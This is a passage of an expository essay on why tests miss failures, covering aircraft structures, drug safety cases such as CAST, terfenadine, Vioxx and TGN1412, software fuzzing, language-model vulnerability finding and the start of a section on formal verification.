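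Boeing could have run a similar test by taking a corroded joint from a 737 in Hawaii and loading it until it broke. By 1974 it knew about the bad bonds, the corrosion and the loose tear straps, so it had reason to try. Running the original test for longer would probably not have helped. After the accident the NTSB recommended testing airliners to at least twice their expected service life, but Boeing's half-fuselage had already passed a test of about that length. The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers look for structures prone to multiple-site damage, which addressed the actual mistake.

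Calling an accident "unavoidable" also affects who takes the blame. Downer recognises that companies could use his idea to excuse themselves, and he offers no simple way to distinguish an honest false belief from a careless one. A reasonable minimum would be to ask what contrary evidence the people who held the belief had already received. By that standard, Aloha was partly an epistemic accident, because nobody expected the cracks to join so quickly, and partly a failure to act on evidence about the joints that had accumulated over 18 years.

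### Why airliners are nevertheless so reliable

If false beliefs can survive any test, airliners should crash much more often than they do. Their critical systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, a rate far too low for a test to demonstrate, yet Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) finds that service records are consistent with it. He returns to this puzzle in his 2024 book, *Rational Accidents*, which takes its title from his newer name for epistemic accidents.

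The difficulty grows with each extra decimal place of reliability. Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that for a system to work 99.99% of the time, engineers must anticipate events that occur once in 10,000 hours. For 99.999%, they must anticipate those that occur once in 100,000 hours, and to cover events that occur once in a billion hours, they would have to think of almost everything.

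Downer answers that they do not. Manufacturers keep much the same basic design for decades, fly it for an enormous number of hours, and investigate crashes and near misses thoroughly enough to correct whatever they had misunderstood. Each practice depends on the others. Rare problems appear only after a great deal of flying, and the lessons are often too specific to apply to a very different aircraft. This makes the industry slow to innovate. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large fuel savings.

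It also means that regulators predict a new model's reliability more from how the previous model performed than from tests, even if their paperwork suggests otherwise. They check that the changes are unlikely to make reliability worse, and expect the new model to do about as well. An army estimates a rifle's reliability in the same way, from how often similar rifles have jammed.

Downer uses Concorde as a test case because its design differed from that of other airliners in almost everything, from the shape of its wings to the heat its skin had to withstand. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but it made only about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took one random airline flight a day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which implies a risk of about 1 in 10 million per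 flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash in 50,000 flights would be about 1 in 200. Concorde was therefore probably much less safe than ordinary airliners, but one crash isn't enough to establish how much less safe it was, or that novelty was the reason.

This method is hard to apply to nuclear reactors. There are too few of them, in too many designs, to build up comparable experience, and the public would not accept meltdowns as a way of learning. But Davis-Besse shows that near misses in even a small fleet can provide useful lessons if someone passes them on.

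Aviation's method can fail too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon because the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Downer finds this worrying because the cause was so ordinary and involved no obscure property of materials. He takes it as a sign that Boeing is losing the culture that made the other practices work. The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, raise a harder problem for a strategy based on stable designs. The MAX was an update of an aircraft that had been in service for half a century, but it contained new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Downer points out that no regulation can perfectly define a "light modification". Someone has to judge whether a change is small enough for the old experience to apply, and that judgment can be wrong for the same reason as a judgment about which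 conditions to include in a test.

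## Drug harms and knowledge of mechanism, from 1987

Aircraft manufacturers can draw on decades of experience with similar designs, but a new drug may act on the body in a way that no earlier drug has. Its developers therefore depend more on understanding its mechanism. Doctors also reason from mechanisms to decide which treatments should work, and in the 1980s this led them to give heart patients drugs that killed some of them.

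### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

At that time about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. Around half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that the cause was arrhythmia, an abnormal heart rhythm. The case for treating survivors with drugs had three steps:

1. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death.
2. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats.
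3. Suppressing the extra beats will therefore prevent deaths.

The first two steps had good support, but the third had almost none. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's official record, notes that earlier trials of such drugs had found no significant benefit. Most of those trials were small, though, and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. A pilot study of 500 patients was encouraging but too small to show any effect on deaths.

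The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began enrolling patients in a full trial in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly and adjusted the dose. Only patients whose extra heartbeats the drug suppressed entered the main trial, which assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. If the treatment then failed to save lives, the reason could not be that the drugs had failed to suppress the beats.

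In April 1989 the trial's safety board found, to its surprise, that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were increasing deaths, and the investigators stopped using them. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

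The third step of the reasoning had failed. Extra beats can be a sign of damaged heart muscle without causing the patient's death. The drugs also slow the electrical signal that crosses the heart, and in damaged muscle this can let the signal circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The exact mechanism was still unknown when the final results came out in 1991. The 2025 review *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scars and poor blood supply in the heart. It also argues that doctors later avoided related drugs, and avoided flecainide in other heart diseases, without evidence that the result applied in those cases.

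Doctors would probably not have noticed the harm in ordinary use. A doctor with 40 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months without the drugs and about three with them. But even without the drugs, there would be about a one in six chance of three or more deaths. Fainting and non-fatal arrhythmias were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so patients' symptoms would not have revealed the harm either.

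### Terfenadine and the hERG channel

The first signal about the allergy drug terfenadine, by contrast, came from ordinary use. The drug went on sale in 1982. In the autumn of 1989, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors at a naval hospital in Maryland described a patient who had developed torsades de pointes while taking it. Torsades de pointes is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Cardiologists had known about it since 1966 and monitored patients who were starting certain heart drugs in case it appeared, but nobody was monitoring people who took terfenadine for hay fever.

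Researchers then worked out the mechanism. After each beat, potassium flows out of the heart's cells through a channel called hERG, helping to reset them for the next beat. A drug that blocks the channel delays the reset, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram and makes torsades more likely.

Terfenadine is a strong hERG blocker, but a liver enzyme called CYP3A4 normally converts nearly all of it into fexofenadine before it reaches the heart. Fexofenadine relieves the allergy and is much safer. *New Insights into Ion Channels* reports that it blocks the channel only at concentrations more than 100 times higher than terfenadine does. Terfenadine became dangerous when substances such as the antifungal drug ketoconazole, the antibiotic erythromycin or grapefruit juice inhibited the enzyme, and unconverted terfenadine built up in the blood. *Beyond Body Weight* points out that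 animals and people both break the drug down efficiently when they take it alone. Even years of testing terfenadine by itself could therefore have missed the harm it caused in combination with these inhibitors.

Geneticists provided further evidence in the 1990s when they found that people with faults in the hERG gene can inherit a long QT interval and the same dangerous rhythm. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* describes how the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine after fexofenadine became available as a replacement. Terfenadine left the market in 1998, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew a similar drug, astemizole, about a year later.

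### What hERG screening catches and misses

Once researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it in drugs that nobody had yet taken. In the usual laboratory test, they put human hERG channels into cultured cells and measure the current through the channels as they add increasing amounts of the drug. They record the concentration that halves the current and compare it with the concentration expected in a patient's blood. International guidelines of 2005 call for this test before human trials and for careful measurement of the QT interval in people afterwards.

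The screen catches many drugs that a chemist would have no other reason to suspect. Cubeddu (2009), in *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias*, explains that the hERG channel has a large cavity that attracts oily molecules, so drugs with different structures can block it. But some drugs, including pentamidine and arsenic trioxide, instead stop new channels from reaching the cell's surface, an effect that a short test of the channels already there can miss. The comparison with blood levels can also mislead. Terfenadine taken alone barely appears in the blood, so a tester who did not consider which other drugs patients might take with it might have thought its safety margin adequate. Drugs can also disturb the heart's rhythm in other ways. Flecainide blocks hERG to some extent, but *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes its effect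 on sodium channels as more important.

The screen also flags safe drugs. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG strongly but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect. The rarer dangerous drugs are, the larger the share of flagged drugs that are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs are dangerous, and a screen flags 90% of those and 20% of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous drugs and 190 safe ones, so about four out of five flagged drugs will be safe. A company that abandons a flagged drug usually never learns whether it was dangerous, just as nobody knows whether Citicorp Center needed its repairs.

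A scheme called CiPA, proposed in 2013, is meant to reduce the false alarms by measuring a drug's effect on several channels and feeding the results into a computer model of a human heart cell. Its proponents acknowledged that the 2005 guidelines had kept drugs with an unrecognised risk of torsades off the market, but complained that the guidelines had also stopped the development of useful drugs.

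### Rofecoxib: a mechanism as an early warning

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protection and can cause bleeding. Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block only COX-2, and the FDA approved it in May 1999.

The enzymes also affect clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clots. Blood vessels make prostacyclin, which inhibits clots, and most researchers had assumed that they also used COX-1 to do so. Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues gave COX-2 inhibitors to volunteers and measured the breakdown products of both substances in their urine. Prostacyclin production appeared to fall by half or more, while thromboxane production was largely unaffected. In 1999 they suggested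 that such drugs might make clotting more likely.

This first signal came from a small test that meant little without a theory of clotting. It was still far from proof. As with the argument for suppressing extra heartbeats, researchers could measure a change, but nobody had observed the effect on patients that they inferred from it.

The heart attacks appeared in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis that Merck published in November 2000. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems compared with naproxen, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, against four on naproxen. (The published paper counted only 17, and in 2005 the journal's editors criticised the omission of the other three.)

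Merck suggested instead that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and rofecoxib had caused none, since naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, as aspirin does. Both explanations had a plausible mechanism, and VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show which explanation was right. The size of the difference made Merck's explanation less likely, because naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents roughly a third. But chance could have exaggerated the difference, which was based on 24 events, and both explanations could have been partly true.

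Merck never completed a trial designed to settle the question. The answer came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial testing whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 people, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, five years after FitzGerald's warning.

Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the existing trials later in 2004 and found that by the end of 2000 the data already showed roughly double the risk of a heart attack with rofecoxib. The choice of comparison drug made no clear difference to this result. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people used the drug, but even a much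 smaller number would have justified a trial in 2001. FitzGerald's hypothesis and the VIGOR results together were a good reason to test rofecoxib against a placebo in people at risk of heart disease, though the hypothesis was not strong enough to justify withdrawing the drug.

### TGN1412, 2006

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Two received a placebo, and the six who received the drug all became critically ill. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, describe how the six men's immune systems released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to each other. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail within a day. All six survived, but two needed prolonged intensive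 care.

Both theory and tests supported the developers. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells. In animals, the antibody and its rodent counterparts had mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which calm immune reactions. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times the one planned for people. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later reported CD28 sequences from 25 monkeys, in which the outer part of the protein was identical to the human one. The antibody attached to human and monkey cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not respond.

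In 2010 researchers proposed a probable reason. People have many effector memory T cells, left over from past infections, that can release large amounts of cytokines. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that these cells keep CD28 on their surface in humans but lose it in macaques. Laboratory rodents do not develop the cells because they live in such clean conditions. The developers had checked the right protein but not which cells carried it. This may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different cells.

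In 2005, the obvious test on human blood would not have revealed the danger either. Scientists at a British government laboratory added TGN1412 to human blood after the trial, and according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007), it did not cause a large release of cytokines. The reaction appeared only when they changed the method. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that human white blood cells responded strongly when the antibody was fixed in place instead of floating freely. The researchers say this procedure would have predicted the disaster. That is probably true, but they developed it knowing what reaction they had to reproduce.

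*TGN1412*, a later review, mentions one small warning sign in the monkeys, a low-level release of cytokines, and argues that it should have made the developers more cautious.

The trial's schedule made the harm worse. Staff began a new infusion every ten minutes, but the first symptoms appeared about an hour after each dose, so they had treated most of the group before anyone felt ill. All six men had back pain or other symptoms within 95 minutes. Waiting two hours after the first man's dose would have spared the other five, and this precaution works even when nobody understands the mechanism. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended later that year that only one person should receive the first dose in trials of this kind.

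### Should mechanisms count as evidence?

Philosophers of medicine have drawn different lessons from such cases. The movement for evidence-based medicine, which began in the early 1990s, ranks randomised trials well above reasoning from mechanisms. Jeremy Howick defended a version of this view in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), with the heart-rhythm trial as one of his main examples. He argued that reasoning from mechanisms often fails because knowledge of the chain from a treatment to its effect on the patient usually has gaps, and because the body is a complex system that can respond in unexpected ways. A chain of five steps, each 90% certain, is only 59% certain as a whole, even if no step is missing.

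Reasoning from mechanism can also make a good treatment look harmful. Beta-blockers reduce the force of the heartbeat, so doctors long avoided giving them to people with heart failure. Trials then showed that the drugs prolong life in many such patients.

Howick did accept mechanisms as evidence when the causal chain has no important gaps and the reasoning allows for the body's complexity. His critics think this still gives mechanisms too small a role. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. A correlation alone might be due to chance, bias or some third factor, while a known mechanism might be too weak to matter, or another mechanism might cancel it.

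The obvious objection is that doctors have often recognised causes and adopted treatments without knowing how they work. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully understand them. Thalidomide was withdrawn decades before anyone found the protein it binds to. Defenders of Russo and Williamson reply that researchers need evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it, and that a good trial can provide this evidence. This answers the objection but weakens the thesis, because a large, well-run trial then seems to satisfy both requirements.

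The disagreement matters less for finding harms than for choosing treatments. If the reasoning about a mechanism is wrong, a doctor who prescribes a drug because of it puts patients at risk, while a researcher who uses it to decide what to test next mostly wastes time and money. FitzGerald's evidence would have been too weak to show that a drug worked, but it was strong enough to justify a trial of whether one did harm. Mechanisms are also the best guide to how far a result applies. The reports on terfenadine concerned one drug, and researchers could check thousands of others only because they understood hERG.

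### Replacing some animal tests

The TGN1412 trial in London has become a standard argument for replacing animal tests with human cells and computer models, which regulators call new approach methodologies. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing, starting with antibodies. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists the first year's progress and presents the trial as proof that human-based methods can be more accurate. It states that laboratory tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But a 2015 paper it cites on the case concluded that tests on whole blood were "poorly predictive" for TGN1412, so the value of a human-cell test depends on the details of the method.

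The agency also argues that more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved. This is weaker evidence against animal testing than it sounds, because many of those drugs fail because they don't work, and the figure leaves out the drugs that animal tests correctly kept from reaching people.

By October 2026 the main changes were these:

- In December 2025, draft guidance allowed developers of many antibodies to replace six-month monkey studies with three-month studies and an assessment of other evidence. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys, at up to $50,000 each.
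- In March 2026, further draft guidance set out how developers should validate the new methods. Officials told reporters that a company could submit results even from a method that nobody had formally validated, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*.
- On 21 September 2026, a new rule replaced terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests". FDA (2026) explained that the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence, and it published 25 examples of the new methods in use.

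So far the rules have changed more than the testing has. The FDA expects to save hundreds of monkeys a year but has yet to set up a system for tracking animal use. The first artificial intelligence tool it qualified for drug development scores liver biopsies in human trials and does not replace an animal test. A liver model had reached the last stages of qualification by April, but Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reported in October that the best-known version, the Liver-Chip, was still awaiting approval.

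The March guidance has four principles for validation. Developers must define exactly what decision a method will support and show that the method reflects human biology, that its results are reliable, and that those results are good enough for the decision. They often test a method on drugs whose effects in people are already known. R&D World's *When can organoids help pharma make the leap* describes a 2022 study that used 870 Liver-Chips, small devices containing living human liver cells, to test 27 drugs. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that damage the liver and wrongly flagged none of the safe ones.

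These are good results from a small sample. Only some of the 27 drugs were safe, so the true false-alarm rate could be above 11%, the upper limit that the rule of three would give if all 27 had been safe. Testing known drugs also mainly checks for known kinds of harm. A chip that detects 20 familiar liver poisons may miss a drug that harms the liver through immune cells the chip does not contain. Animal tests can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, because animals have all their organs, but they can also miss serious ones. In 1993 fialuridine, a hepatitis drug that had caused no liver problems in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys, caused liver failure in seven of 15 people, five of whom died.

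Using both kinds of test would help only where one catches harms the other misses, and some harms do not yet have a validated alternative test. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* that outside researchers consider the plan's first year a real departure from past practice but found few validated non-animal methods for cancer risk, long-term organ damage or harm to a developing fetus. Companies still rely mainly on tests in pregnant animals to detect the kind of damage that thalidomide caused.

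## Fuzzing and undiscovered software flaws, from 1988

In fuzzing, a tool generates huge numbers of inputs, runs a program on each one and checks for crashes. Software testers can run far more trials than any drug company because a crash on a test machine hurts no one, while a drug trial can injure the people who take part. Testers also do not have to guess in advance what might go wrong, so fuzzing can reveal failure modes that nobody has listed.

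### Random characters and Unix, 1988–1995

One stormy night in 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was using his work computer over a telephone line. The rain caused noise on the line, which added random characters to what he typed. He was used to noisy lines, but he was surprised that the extra characters crashed basic programs. That autumn, according to the University of Wisconsin, he assigned the problem to his graduate class as a project.

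Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 utilities for the Unix operating system, everyday tools such as text editors and spelling checkers. They reported the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which a journal published in 1990. On each of the six systems they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's version of Unix had been through commercial product testing but was as prone to these errors as the others.

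Most of the causes were mistakes experienced programmers already knew about. A common one was storing incoming text in a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. The Internet worm of November 1988 had broken into computers by exploiting the same kind of mistake. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study in 1995 and found that the systems had noticeably improved but still failed at significant rates.

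### The coverage-guided loop

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose that a program rejects any file that does not begin with a particular four-byte code. A random file has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of getting past that check. Modern fuzzers such as AFL and Google's LibFuzzer do better by recording which parts of the code each input reaches:

1. Start with a small collection of inputs.
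2. Pick one and change it at random, for example by altering a byte.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which branches it takes. (A branch is one of the ways a program can continue after a decision.)
4. If the program crashes, save the input for the programmers.
5. If the input reached a new branch, or took a known branch noticeably more often, add it to the collection.
6. Go back to step 2.

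Step 5 lets the fuzzer build on partly correct inputs. If the program checks the four-byte code one byte at a time, an input with the right first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and can then find the second byte. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding the whole code takes about 1,000 changes in the right places instead of billions. But if the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct code reaches no new branch, so the fuzzer can't build on it.

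### Detecting failures that do not crash

A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure. Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs, so a program that produced a wrong answer passed. Whether an error caused a crash could also depend on the computer. Reading from memory address zero, a common error, stopped a program at once on a Sun computer, but on a VAX the program carried on with meaningless data.

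Testers now use tools called sanitizers to detect errors while fuzzing a program. AddressSanitizer, for example, checks each use of memory and stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside its permitted memory. Testers can also run several programs that should give the same answer and compare the results, as researchers did in random tests of compilers, including CompCert.

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, showed how much a test without a detector could miss. OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. A version released in March 2012 added a "heartbeat", a message that one computer sends to check that another is still there. The message contains some text and states its length, and the other computer sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. If the stated length was too long, the reply also included whatever came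 next in the server's memory, possibly passwords or encryption keys.

A test that sent only correct heartbeats would not have revealed Heartbleed. A fuzzer that sent an incorrect length would probably have missed it too, because the server replied and kept running. In 2014 Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw while reviewing the code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a testing tool. A year after the announcement, the journalist Hanno Böck fuzzed the old version with AFL and AddressSanitizer and found the flaw in about six hours. He knew what he was looking for, as did the scientists who reproduced the TGN1412 reaction after the trial, but neither tool was specific to this flaw.

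### OSS-Fuzz and the code it does not reach

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

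Even 10 trillion inputs a day is a tiny sample of what a program might receive. At that rate, testing every possible eight-byte input would take about 5,000 years.

To test a library, a programmer writes a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to particular functions. The fuzzer never reaches code that no harness calls. In 2024 Google used language models to write new harnesses, and one of them exposed a memory error in OpenSSL. According to The Hacker News (2024), Google thought the error had probably existed for two decades and that the existing harnesses, written by people, could not have found it. A faulty harness can also hide flaws. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, 25 years old, that came to light in 2026 after researchers repaired a broken harness. Both flaws went undetected through years of fuzzing after Heartbleed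 drew attention to OpenSSL.

### Estimating what remains

In 1989 Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a program. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species a survey has missed. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to fuzzing by treating each behaviour of a program, such as taking a particular branch, as a species. One of these methods is an estimator that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If n inputs have shown f₁ behaviours exactly once each, the chance that the next input shows something new is about

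U = f₁/n

To see why, suppose each input shows one behaviour, and behaviour i has probability pᵢ. After n inputs, the expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all behaviours. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that behaviour i is absent from the first n − 1 inputs and appears on the nth, so the sum is the chance that the nth input shows a new behaviour.

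Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If only 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once after ten million inputs, the chance has fallen to about 1 in 500,000. The tester can use this estimate to decide whether to continue.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the estimate also puts an upper bound on the risk of an error. If no input has exposed an error so far, any error would be a new behaviour, so the next input is at least as likely to show something new as to expose an error. In the example, that bound is 50 in a million. The rule of three gives a tighter bound of 3 in a million from the same error-free run, so the Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing whether the fuzzer is still finding anything new.

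Both figures apply only to inputs generated in the same way. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs in response to earlier results, so the estimate applies less well to it than to a purely random fuzzer. An attacker also chooses inputs deliberately, and may choose one that the fuzzer would almost never generate. The estimate also leaves out any code that the harness doesn't reach.

### The rising cost of each new flaw

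In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs to study how the number of flaws found increases with computing power. They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. In one set of programs, 512 machines could do in under a minute what one machine did in nearly six hours. But finding each additional flaw in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

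This happens because the flaws that are easiest to trigger appear first. A flaw that appears with probability p on each input takes about 1/p inputs to find. If one flaw appears once in a million inputs, the next once in ten million and a third once in a hundred million, each takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds five new flaws by using 100 times as many machines. Once it has fixed them, an attacker who again uses 100 times as many machines should expect to find no more than five.

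They simulated thousands of machines by rescaling time, so that eight hours on one machine counted as one hour on eight. This assumes that the machines share their results perfectly, so real machines would need more computing time. The pattern was not entirely regular. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, the fuzzer's coverage suddenly jumped after a period of slow growth. A long stretch without discoveries can therefore mean that the fuzzer is stuck while a lot of code remains to explore.

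The effort needed to find a flaw depends on the method as well as the flaw. Someone reading the code may easily notice that a check is missing, even if random changes would trigger the flaw only once in a trillion inputs.

### Language models that read code

Since 2024, language models have also found flaws by reading code. In November 2024, Big Sleep, a project of Google's security researchers and Google DeepMind, reported a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. The Big Sleep team then tried to find it by fuzzing and had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time.

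In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, finished its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that used language models, fuzzers and other tools to search open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could count the ones that every system missed, which is impossible in ordinary software. But they had thought of those flaws themselves, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a system can find unanticipated ones. According to a 2026 abstract listed on Vulners, the seven published systems were still largely unusable outside the contest.

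The largest claims concern Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave to a limited group of companies and software maintainers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had the model read a program's source code, suggest where a flaw might be, and run the program to check. A second copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

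One of its discoveries was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video-processing library. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line fails only when a video frame is divided into tens of thousands of pieces, whereas ordinary frames have a handful. Once a fuzzer has reached the line, coverage does little to guide it toward such an extreme case. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

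The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Triggering the flaw required two conditions that seem to exclude each other, but a missing check and the way computers handle very large numbers allowed both to be true. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

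### How reliable are the reports?

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Outsiders could not check much of it in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% of the 1,752 were real, but rated only 62.4% high or critical themselves.

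Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, accepted that the model was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but he found it strange that almost none had been patched and objected to the lack of detail. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public list five months into the project. It counted 202 fixed findings and a larger number that were duplicates or had been withdrawn. It also cited Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl. He received five reports: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability.

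Stenberg's five reports are too few to contradict a rate of 90.6%. Maintainers have limited time, so a slow repair does not show that a flaw was imaginary. The individual cases with published details and patches are much better supported than the total of 23,019. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes lag behind reports elsewhere too. By August 2026, Trail of Bits, another security company, had used AI to report 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects, and the maintainers had merged fixes for 466.

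### Understanding, testing or both?

A fuzzer adjusts its inputs according to what a program does, but it has no information about what the program is for or what its code means. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this "adaptivity without semantic grounding".

Searches like those with Mythos Preview combine theory and testing. When the model identifies a missing check and predicts that a certain kind of input will cause a crash, it applies a theory of how the code works, whether or not it understands code as a programmer does. The prediction is often wrong, so the model runs the program to test it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. Without such a detector, plausible but false reports would be much harder to filter out.

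Reading code is most valuable for finding errors that cause no crash and break no memory rule. One bug that Trail of Bits reported made a library accept certain forged digital signatures. The program runs normally when this happens, so a fuzzer can find the error only if someone has first specified which signatures are invalid. A reader who knows what a signature is for can see that the program is wrong, and can then write a test to prove it.

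These searches have not yet produced a good estimate of how many flaws remain. Anthropic sent each copy of the model to a different file, partly so that the copies would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. This saves money, but the Good–Turing method compares the flaws found once with those found repeatedly. To make a similar estimate, researchers would have to search the same code several times independently and count the flaws that only one search found.

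## Formal verification and the flaws it finds or misses, from 1995

Fuzzing and code review can find flaws in a program, but neither can show that none are left. Formal verification attempts to show this by proving mathematically that a program or protocol meets a written specification, given stated assumptions about whatever the proof doesn't cover. These proofs have held up well, and the flaws people later found in verified systems usually came from an incomplete specification or a false assumption.

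### What a proof covers

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give a small example. A library lets other programs read a stream of data in pieces, with functions to open the stream, read from it and close it. Let c be the number of bytes in the stream, p the current position and k the number of bytes a program asks for. The read stays inside the stream only if

p + k ≤ c

By mistake, the library checks only that k ≤ c. Suppose that the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The first read stays within the stream. On the second, p is 40 and only 24 bytes remain, but the library allows the full read because 40 is less than 64. It then copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream, the same kind of error as Heartbleed.

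Suppose somebody proves that a short program using this library never crashes, whatever the stream contains. The program opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read p is 0, so the two conditions are the same and the proof is correct. The proof covers every possible stream of up to 64 megabytes, far more than any fuzzer could try, but it does not cover a second read.

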